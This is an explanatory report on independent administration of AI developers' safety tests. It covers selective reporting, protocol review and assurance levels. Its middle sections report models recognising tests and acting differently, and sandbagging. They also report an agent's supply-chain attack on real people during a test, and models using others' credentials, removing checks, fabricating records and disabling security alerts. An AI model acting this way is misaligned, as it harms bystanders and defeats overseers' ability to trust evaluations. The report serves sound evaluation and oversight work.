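# Independent administration of AI developers' own safety tests and audits

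## What would it mean for an outside body to administer a developer's own safety test?

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, test them for danger before release and often again afterwards. In most cases the developer writes the test procedure, or protocol, which sets out what to test and how, how to score the results, and what counts as passing. The developer's staff then usually run the tests, and the company publishes its own account of what they found.

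Under independent administration, the developer would still write the test, but an outside organisation, the administering body, would take over most of the other work. It would check the protocol, appoint and train the evaluators who carry it out, set the dates and report what happened. The purpose is to give relying parties (regulators, insurers, customers and anyone else outside the company who acts on the result) better evidence than the company's word.

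### How developers test, and why outsiders discount the results

Researchers test an AI model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do. The developer may respond to a worrying ability by making the public version refuse certain requests, and to worrying conduct by disclosing it or postponing the release.

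Test formats vary a good deal in cost. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes four in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025. Question sets are cheap and cover many topics, and another AI model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. Human studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as internet search.

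These tests are part of a developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, the typical framework has two stages, both carried out by internal teams. The teams first check whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

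In an invented example, a developer has built an AI agent, a model that works through tasks on a computer by itself, opening files, sending messages and running programs. Before selling it to offices, the developer writes a protocol of 300 office tasks, such as reconciling invoices, freeing up space on a shared drive and moving a customer list into a new database. The protocol also forbids certain actions. One is deleting a log, the record a computer system keeps of what people and programs have done on it, because that would destroy the evidence needed to check the agent's work. The model passes only if it takes no forbidden action in any task.

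Now suppose the developer announces a pass. An outsider can doubt it without suspecting anyone of lying.

The developer chose both the tasks and the conditions of the test. If no task gives the agent a reason to touch a log, the agent can easily avoid the offence. The AI Security Institute lists conditions that change a model's measured performance, including the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how varied the output is, extra training, and the software around the model. An agent might pass only because the prompt tells it to leave logs alone, and a customer's prompt might not include that instruction.

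The more times a developer runs its own test, the more likely it is to get a clean result by chance. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 300 chance of doing something forbidden in each task, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of getting through all 300 tasks cleanly is (299/300)^300, or about 37%. A developer that runs the whole protocol five times then has roughly a 90% chance (1 − 0.63^5) of seeing at least one clean run. It may have had honest reasons for each rerun, such as a bug in the simulated office. But if it reports only the clean run, the agent will look much safer than it would if readers saw all five. Because the developer decides what to publish, readers may never learn about the other runs.

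*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper proposing a method of independent evaluation, says that companies' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and commendably open, but that the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity, which is why companies don't audit their own financial statements. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that campaigns for outside audits, complains in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and "they kind of write their own rules." Developers concede part of this. OpenAI, for example, lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outside assessors.

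People who rely on a developer's published results cannot tell whether a pass reflects careful testing, luck or selective reporting, so they have to discount every pass. None of this shows that any particular result is wrong.

### Five tasks, and who does them

"Testing" covers several jobs that different people could do. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes developing an evaluation from conducting it and from interpreting it. Describing independent administration requires a slightly finer division into five tasks: writing the protocol, approving it as fit to run, running it, reporting the result, and deciding what follows (whether to release, buy or insure the model, or add safeguards to it). Arrangements loosely called "independent testing" differ considerably in who does each task.

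| Task | Self-testing | Open-ended outside testing | Review of a developer's report | Independent administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | Developer | Outside evaluator | Developer | Developer |
| Approving it | Developer | Outside evaluator | Developer; reviewer may criticise it later | Administering body |
| Running it | Developer | Outside evaluator | Developer | Evaluators whom the administering body appoints |
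| Reporting the result | Developer | Outside evaluator, sometimes with the developer's approval | Developer; reviewer adds an opinion | Administering body |
| Deciding what follows | Developer and relying parties | Developer and relying parties | Developer and relying parties | Developer and relying parties |

Real cases don't fit the columns neatly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own suite of software tasks, a fairly pure form of open-ended outside testing. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version METR calls "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, so METR did not fully control the report.

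The bottom row is deliberately the same in every column. An administering body would report publicly that the agent deleted a log in task 212, but it would not forbid the sale. If the developer replied that the file was not really a log, the body would not necessarily settle the dispute, since that is an adjudicator's separate job.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far writing a safety test can be separated from running it. The paper distinguishes authority over design (deciding what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on), and codes who did what in three joint exercises by a network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore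 and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any models. The paper also describes the reverse, "execution without design", in which an institution runs tests that others designed, and gives the EU's AI Office as an example.

So the division of labour that administration requires does occur, though in these exercises fellow public institutes wrote the tests, rather than companies with a product to sell. The same research also points to a weakness that the table does not show. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator as controlling its infrastructure only if no provider can withdraw it at will. An administering body that ran the 300 tasks on the developer's servers, through an account the developer could close, would be able to run the test only as long as the developer allowed it.

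Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result accurately can take extensive knowledge of how the test was built. For example, a scorer may need to know whether moving a log to another folder counts as deleting it. The people who know how the protocol was meant to be read work for the developer, so an administering body would have to ask them such questions before the test starts and write down the answers. Otherwise, it would have to consult the developer about the score halfway through.

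### Where administration fits among the kinds of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by three functions, and administration overlaps with only one of them.

Confirmation means checking whether the developer's own assessment was sound. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests (replication testing), examine whether the tests measure what the developer says they measure (methodology review), or trace the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion (holistic review). Robustness means testing the same safety claim by other methods, either with the assessor's own tests or by trying to break the safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps design an internal test.

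Administering a developer's own test is a form of confirmation, and it most closely resembles replication testing. In both, outsiders follow the developer's written procedure, ideally with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum reports that this often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer originally ran the test, scoring methods with unnoticed biases, and models that respond very differently to small changes in the prompt. A reader of the developer's report could not see these problems.

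In replication, outsiders repeat part of a test after the developer has run it and has a result, most commonly the parts that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Under administration, the outside body's run would produce the official result. The body would log every attempt, including those it abandoned, so a developer could no longer pick the best of five official runs. Administration also includes part of methodology review, since the body must approve the protocol before running it. Combining the two is useful because, as the Forum acknowledges, methodology review alone cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

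The limits of replication also apply to outside administration. Outsiders need a model nearly identical to the one in question and complete documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rules, which the Forum says is often difficult to achieve. Full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and some techniques may expose trade secrets. Models are also not deterministic, so the same agent may behave differently when given the same task twice. At the failure rate assumed above, if the 300 tasks were administered twice, honestly and identically, one run would pass and the other fail nearly half the time.

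Outside administration cannot make a test robust. A body that faithfully runs 300 badly chosen tasks will still report a pass. Open-ended testing by people with their own ideas about what might go wrong would still be necessary, as would some check on the quality of the protocol.

The Forum that produced this classification is made up of the companies whose models are under assessment, and its report lets them decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. OpenAI's framework, as it stood in 2025, is an example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 25% on third-party replication. The framework provided for outside evaluation only if OpenAI judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It contained no explicit general commitment to have anyone repeat OpenAI's tests.

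### Why let the developer write the protocol at all?

If the developer's involvement is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests as well as administer them. Thurnherr and colleagues consider having government institutes write the tests, write them jointly with contractors, or pay independent groups to write them. They weigh these options against the developer's advantages in expertise, access to the model and cost.

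The case for having the company write the test is strongest when the test has to fit a particular model. Drawing out everything a model can do often takes many rounds of trial and error on that model, so writing the test can require as much access as running it. The developer already has that access and knows what tools the agent uses and which mistakes it made during training. An outsider writing the office protocol from scratch might spend weeks discovering that the agent tends to delete files when a disk fills up, which the developer's engineers could have explained on the first day. Governments could in principle build the same knowledge, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that regulators rarely have the specialist expertise to design good criteria.

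An engineer who knows that the agent deletes files when a disk fills up also knows which task to leave out of the test. Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest when a company develops, conducts or interprets an evaluation, and a sharper one when regulators will rely on the result. They also cite research showing that developers can train or prompt models to hide particular abilities or to hit target scores. In the office example, the developer has the 300 tasks and could keep adjusting the agent until it passes them, without making it any more careful elsewhere. Developers still want to steer the testing when outsiders are involved. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

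Thurnherr and colleagues say that how much this matters depends on how serious the danger is and whether outsiders can verify the evaluation. Independent administration helps with verification because an outside body, not the developer, runs the test and reports the results. The conflict is then concentrated in the written protocol, which other people can at least read and criticise. That looks like a reasonable trade for a test of office conduct, where the developer's knowledge is valuable and nothing is classified. It looks worse for a test of help with biological weapons, because governments may have the relevant knowledge, and Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable bodies to play a bigger part when companies' incentives point elsewhere.

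### Bodies that do part of the job

As of early December 2026, no known organisation handles the whole process of approving a protocol written by an AI developer, appointing and training evaluators, running the protocol on a set date and reporting the outcome.

The AI Security Institute designs the tests it runs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes four groups that work inside the company. One of them will examine how good OpenAI's existing conduct tests are, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That is closer to reviewing the tests than to administering them.

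Two newer plans might come closer to outside administration. In one, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. It would set standards for testing before release and certify outside auditors, according to press reports cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Whether it would assess any models itself was still under discussion in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and there has been no news of a launch since.

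Separately, those three companies and Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House statement describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety" (quoted in CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). That could mean anything from reading the developer's reports to running its tests. Evidence about full administration therefore has to come from partial cases like these, and from fields such as arbitration, accounting and environmental auditing.

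## What would a properly administered test prove?

Suppose an administering body runs the 300-task office test once, exactly as the developer wrote it, and publishes the result that the agent took no forbidden action. A company thinking of buying the agent wants to know whether to give it access to the company's files. To base that decision on the published result, the company has to accept five claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

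1. The evaluators followed the protocol. They used the specified tasks, prompts, settings and scoring rules. The administering body can vouch for this directly, because its own evaluators did the work and kept the records.
2. The body reported the result in full, including any failed or abandoned runs. It can vouch for this too, as long as the developer has no power to edit the report.
3. The protocol measures the danger. An agent that would delete logs in a real office would also do it somewhere in the 300 tasks. Running the tasks carefully is no evidence of this.
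4. The model that customers use is the one that the evaluators tested. The body can support this claim if it checks the version.
5. The model is safe enough for the customer's purpose. This depends on all the other claims, and also on how much harm the customer can tolerate.

Checking that the version tested is the version on sale is difficult. The body can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. The two will differ if anyone has altered even one weight. But an agent also includes a prompt, a set of tools and the software that connects them, and the developer can change any of these in an afternoon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every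 audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the office agent, the body might state that its result applies to one set of weights with one prompt and one list of tools.

Whether the agent is safe enough depends on the buyer. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in 6,000 tasks, an office that gives it 10,000 tasks a day should expect between one and two such actions daily. A firm with hourly backups might accept that rate, but a hospital legally required to keep its access logs probably could not accept one a month.

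### How far should one pass move a reader?

The claim that the protocol measures the danger is the easiest to overlook, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Assume that agents come in only two kinds. A safe agent takes a forbidden action once in 6,000 tasks, and an unsafe agent does so in 0.4% of tasks, which is 24 times as often. Assume also that tasks and runs are independent, so that what happens in one has no bearing on the next. An agent passes if it gets through all 300 tasks cleanly:

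- Safe agent: (1 − 1/6,000)^300 ≈ 0.951, so it passes about 95% of the time.
- Unsafe agent: (1 − 0.004)^300 ≈ 0.300, so it passes about 30% of the time.

Before the test, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is unsafe. Bayes' rule gives the chance after one honest pass:

(0.20 × 0.300) / (0.20 × 0.300 + 0.80 × 0.951) = 0.060 / 0.821 ≈ 7%

Now suppose that the developer runs the test itself, allows itself up to five attempts and announces a pass if it gets one. An unsafe agent fails all five attempts with a probability of about 0.70^5, or 17%, so the developer can announce a pass for it 83% of the time. A safe agent will almost certainly pass at least once. A reader who knows about this practice should conclude:

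(0.20 × 0.832) / (0.20 × 0.832 + 0.80 × 1.000) = 0.166 / 0.966 ≈ 17%

In a third scenario an administering body runs the test once, honestly, but an unsafe agent can recognise nine test tasks in ten and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 30 tasks can catch it. It gets through them with a probability of 0.996^30, or about 89%:

(0.20 × 0.887) / (0.20 × 0.887 + 0.80 × 0.951) = 0.177 / 0.938 ≈ 19%

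The same results are perhaps easier to see as a head count. Of 1,000 agents, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe.

| How the pass came about | Unsafe agents with a pass | Safe agents with a pass | Unsafe share of those with a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, reported whatever the result | 60 of 200 | 761 of 800 | 7% |
| Up to five private runs, with only a pass reported | 166 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 17% |
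| One run, reported whatever the result; unsafe agents recognise 270 of the 300 tasks | 177 of 200 | 761 of 800 | 19% |

A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe agents pass more often than unsafe ones. When a working test is run honestly, safe agents pass about 3.2 times as often. Private reruns reduce that ratio to 1.2, and independent administration restores it by recording every run. If agents recognize that they are being tested, the ratio falls to 1.07, and independent administration does not prevent this.

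This can happen even if the agent recognises nothing. If 270 of the tasks never give it a reason to touch a log, the calculation gives the same result.

Repeating the test does no harm if the body reports every run. If the working test produces five clean runs out of five, fewer than one in a thousand agents with that record are unsafe. When unsafe agents recognise nine tasks in ten, five clean runs out of five still leave a 15% chance that the agent is unsafe. Both figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because an agent that behaved well in a task once will probably do so again, so five runs of the same 300 tasks provide less evidence than five independent tests. Making the test longer doesn't solve this problem either. With 3,000 tasks, 300 of them unrecognised, a pass would reduce the chance that the agent is unsafe to 11%, but 39% of safe agents would fail by chance.

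A failure remains more informative than a pass when the test is flawed. In the working test, one failed run raises the chance that the agent is unsafe from 20% to 78%. If unsafe agents recognise most of the tasks, a failure still raises it to 37%. A body that runs a mediocre protocol may therefore do more good by publishing failures than by publishing passes.

All of these percentages depend on how likely the reader thought it was, before the test, that the agent was unsafe. A reader who started at 50% would drop to 24% after one honest pass, while the first reader dropped to 7%. Real agents also misbehave at every possible rate, so there is no sharp division between safe and unsafe. An agent that breaks the rules in 1% of tasks would still pass about one time in twenty. The administering body therefore has good reason to publish what happened and how many times it ran the test, and to let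 readers estimate the probability of danger themselves.

### Do models really recognise tests?

Evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, suggests that the figure of nine tasks in ten is plausible.

In 2025, researchers showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Clues included odd formatting and synthetic web pages. The models also guessed "test" too often.

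Those models were answering a direct question, but more recent ones raise the matter unprompted. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than being sure of it, and the figure, which comes from one model in one test, doesn't measure how often the thought changed what the model did. Still, a protocol that relies on the model not suspecting a test would be unreliable with this model.

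The same research gives reason to expect that test awareness will become harder to measure. Testers commonly look for it in the reasoning a model writes as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. If the written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what a model is doing, a low count of stated suspicions will be less reassuring.

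Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal states. An investigator with tools for reading those states goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the states connect a given thought to something the model does. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the change in behaviour. That estimate is what matters to anyone relying on the test, because a model could recognise every task without distorting the result if it behaved the same way regardless,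 a property cheema calls evaluation invariance.

### Which way does awareness push the result?

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, and some experiments support this concern. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, described experiments in which researchers directly altered a model's awareness of being tested. According to the talk's summary, covert harmful behaviour increased when they removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. The 19% figure in the office example is based on the assumption that models behave this way.

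By contrast, OpenAI found that six models behaved less safely in a test than in similar situations in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases but only 5% to 24% of real ones.

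What the models thought the test was for seems to explain the difference. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the agent the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it, while telling it only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. This experiment is the strongest part of the study, since the comparison with real use relies on approximate matching and only six models.

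The two findings are compatible. A model can behave well just for the test if it knows it is being watched and knows what good conduct would look like. But if it misreads the test's purpose, it may fail a test it would have passed had it not thought about the purpose at all.

For the office test, this means that awareness can make a failure unreliable as well as a pass, so a developer that complained about an unfair result would sometimes be right. Suppose that safe agents, confused about what the tasks are for, take a forbidden action once in 600 test tasks but only once in 6,000 real ones. They would then fail the test 39% of the time. If unsafe agents behave the same in the test as at work, a failed run would raise the chance that the agents are unsafe from 20% to only 31%, compared with 78% when the test works properly.

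The test was still useful for comparing models, even though it got the absolute rate badly wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But a buyer who wants to know how often an agent will delete a log needs the absolute rate. OpenAI also warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A sound protocol could therefore become useless within months, even if nobody changes it.

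A model can also make itself look harmless on a test of dangerous ability by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report, its written argument about how dangerous its models are. A model might underperform on its own initiative, for instance to improve its chances of release, or because a person told it to. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

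### What a body can do about recognition, and what it can't

An administering body could at least record every sign that the model suspected a test and publish the count beside the result. But it should be wary of using that count to excuse bad conduct.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the victims rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators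 treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, if the office agent deletes a log and remarks that the office is obviously fake, the body should report both and score the task as a failure.

Other kinds of evidence are needed to make up for what the test misses. One is a test built from real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a method in which the new model continues anonymised conversations from a recent model's use. For agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. The office developer could do this with records from its existing customers, which would also bring in tasks that nobody thought to write. The method reduces the clues that the situation is artificial but doesn't remove them all, since a simulated tool that contradicts itself can reveal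 the test.

OpenAI also gives AI auditor agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour, changing the tasks as they go. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that kept them from finishing a task, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Monitoring of the company's own work also revealed an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it counted the alerts as messages. The office test could easily include that last case, but only if a developer thought of it first.

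### Reporting findings without giving assurance

If administering a test can support only some of the claims a buyer cares about, the body administering it needs a way to report the result without appearing to support the rest. Accountants already do this through agreed-upon procedures engagements. The international standard for these engagements is ISRS 4400 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

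Suppose a bank wants to know about a borrower's stock before lending against it. The borrower hires an accountant to pick 50 items from the stock ledger by an agreed method, look for each in the warehouse and report how many are there. The accountant reports that 47 were there and three were not, and gives no opinion on whether the ledger is accurate or the loan is wise. The borrower acknowledges that the procedures suit the purpose, and the accountant makes no claim that they do. Under the standard, a finding has to be a factual result that someone could objectively verify.

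In an assurance engagement, an accountant gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion, such as that the accounts are fairly presented, and has to decide what to examine and how much of it is enough. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, those decisions are already in the agreement.

A report on the office agent could follow the same pattern. The evaluators could write that they ran these 300 tasks once, on this version and under these settings, and saw no forbidden action in 299 of them, but that the agent deleted a log in task 212. Writing "the agent is safe" would be assurance. Writing "the agent passed an independent safety test" would in effect be assurance too, since most readers would take it to mean that the agent is safe.

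The comparison is imperfect because the administering body approves the protocol before running it, and readers may take approval as an endorsement. Accountants face a milder version of this problem, because the standard forbids them to take on procedures they know are unsuitable for the purpose. The body would have to say what its approval covers, for example that the instructions are clear enough to follow and the scoring rules are unambiguous. It would also have to say whether it has a view on the tasks themselves.

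A fair objection is that disclaimers don't work, and that an independent name on a weak test will mislead people more than the developer's own press release would have. The arithmetic partly supports this. A reader who doesn't know that the agent recognises most of the tasks will conclude from an honest pass that the figure is 7%, when it should be 19%. The same reader might have heavily discounted the developer's announcement and ended up closer to the truth. Factual reporting is safe only if the report also includes what the body knows about the test's weaknesses, such as the number of tasks in which the agent mentioned a test.

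### Compliance reviews and levels of assurance

Other proposals are meant to support a broader conclusion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which an outside party assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper was written.

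A compliance review can uncover facts that no run of the test would reveal. If the office developer's framework promises a fresh test before every major update, a reviewer can compare the list of updates with the list of tests and find any update that was released untested. After such an update, customers may be using a different model from the one the evaluators examined. Reviewers can also interview staff, who sometimes tell outsiders what they have not told their managers, although Homewood and colleagues expect others to keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of retaliation.

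A reviewer, however, measures the company against its own promises, and a company can comply fully even if those promises are weak. Homewood and colleagues leave whether the framework would control the danger to a separate adequacy review. Vague promises also make compliance itself hard to assess. Homewood and colleagues cite a passage in which Anthropic says it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, a commitment the company could hardly break. A reviewer faced with such wording can report that compliance is impossible to determine, or spend a lot of time deciding what the words should mean.

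Their remedy is to turn promises into conditions that someone can check. A reviewer might translate the framework into a list of specific controls and look for each one. "We test regularly" could become "for every change to the weights, the records show a completed 300-task run dated before release". The more precise the control, the closer the reviewer's job comes to the accountant's count of warehouse stock. The reviewer still has to use judgement to combine the items into an overall verdict, which can be wrong. A mistaken finding of compliance gives false comfort, and a mistaken finding of non-compliance brings the company undeserved bad publicity.

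Brundage and colleagues go further and propose auditing the whole company, covering its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They grade these audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, auditors depend less on the company's account and examine more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements.

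Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company under audit only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. This limits how firmly an administering body could promise that the system tested is the one sold. It can compare fingerprints and catch a careless substitution, but nobody yet has a method that would reliably expose a developer determined to switch systems.

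An administered test would sit towards the lower end of this scale, because it concerns one system and follows a procedure that the company wrote. Brundage and colleagues would probably not call it an audit, because they want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate the ones a company has selected. Their view conflicts with the idea of administering a developer's protocol, and the office example supports them when the protocol is poor. If the protocol is good, an auditor could use the administered result as one piece of evidence, and would know exactly how many times anyone ran the test.

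## Who checks that the developer's test is worth running?

A buyer learns almost nothing from an honest run of a bad test, so someone has to judge the protocol before the run. The administering body is well placed to do this because it can decline to run the test. It has to check whether a pass under the protocol would support the claim the developer hopes to make.

Suppose the developer of the office agent submits its 300-task test as a draft protocol. If the agent passes a single run, the developer plans to advertise that the agent does something forbidden in fewer than one task in 10,000.

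### Reading the draft

The draft describes the danger only as "forbidden actions", so the reviewers would first ask which events worry the developer and count the tasks in which each could happen. If only 30 of the 300 tasks give the agent access to a log, only those 30 test for log deletion. The reviewers would also mark tasks that an agent could easily recognise as tests.

The draft identifies the agent by its product name, but the reviewers need to know exactly which weights, prompt, tools and safeguards the agent uses, and whether the developer trained it on any of the 300 tasks. They can't see most of this from outside, so they have to ask the developer. METR did something similar when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

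The next issue is elicitation, which is how hard the testers try to draw out the behaviour. An agent with plenty of disk space and no deadline has little reason to delete anything. A serious test would fill the disk, make a log the largest file on it and have a simulated manager ask for the job to be finished by noon. In a test of dangerous ability, elicitation means getting the model's best performance, for instance by giving it better tools, several attempts or extra training. In both cases a half-hearted tester gets a reassuring result, so the protocol has to specify how much effort the testers must make.

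The scoring rules need the same care, because a developer that could choose them after seeing the results could choose the score it preferred. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the model's "task horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can manage. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts it classed as cheating as failures, but rose above 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts the test, when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

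For the same reason, the body should hold a dated copy of the pass mark before the first run. The protocol should list every acceptable reason for a rerun, such as a crash of the simulated office. Someone who hasn't seen the score should decide whether one of those reasons applies.

Minor faults will still occur during the run. If the customer database fails to load in task 212, the agent has no chance to misbehave, so scoring the task as clean would overstate how well it behaves. The evaluators should record the task as void and replace it with a spare task that the developer wrote in advance. The protocol should set a limit on void tasks, perhaps ten, above which the whole run doesn't count.

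### What the protocol and the report should disclose

Reviewers can use *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting dangerous-ability tests, as a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They designed it for question sets on chemical and biological weapons, but expect much of it to apply to other dangers. The table lists the standard's six headings and, for each, what the office developer might settle in advance.

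| STREAM heading | What the report should disclose | What the office protocol could fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample task with the model's response | Log deletion is one named danger, and a single deletion fails the test |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of tasks, who or what grades them, and how well graders agree | 300 tasks, a definition of "deleting", and two graders for any doubtful case |
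| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques the testers used | Weights, prompt and tools, and the pressures in each task |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | One run, with the statistical upper limit printed beside a clean result |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another comparison | The previous version of the agent does the same tasks |
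| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, whether the developer registered those conditions in advance, and any notable disagreements | The exact sentence that the developer may publish after a pass |

Some details of a weapons test would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, and printing that party's statement in the report. A body that administered the test would already have the details.

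STREAM covers the quality of reporting but not the quality of the test, so a developer could disclose everything about 300 useless tasks and do well on the checklist. The summary checklist also has no separate item for departures from the planned procedure, so an administering body would have to add one.

### Are 300 tasks enough?

The reviewers can check the developer's planned claim with a short calculation. If *p* is the chance of a forbidden action in any one task, the chance of a clean run is again (1 − *p*)^300, as long as the tasks are independent. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 5% and solve:

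(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A clean run therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would pass less than one time in twenty. In general, *n* clean tasks show that the rate is below about 3/*n*, at the same confidence level.

The advertised rate is a hundred times lower than that limit, and the test can barely tell a good agent from a poor one at such rates:

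| True rate of forbidden actions | Chance of a clean 300-task run |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 250 (the "unsafe" agent of the earlier example) | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

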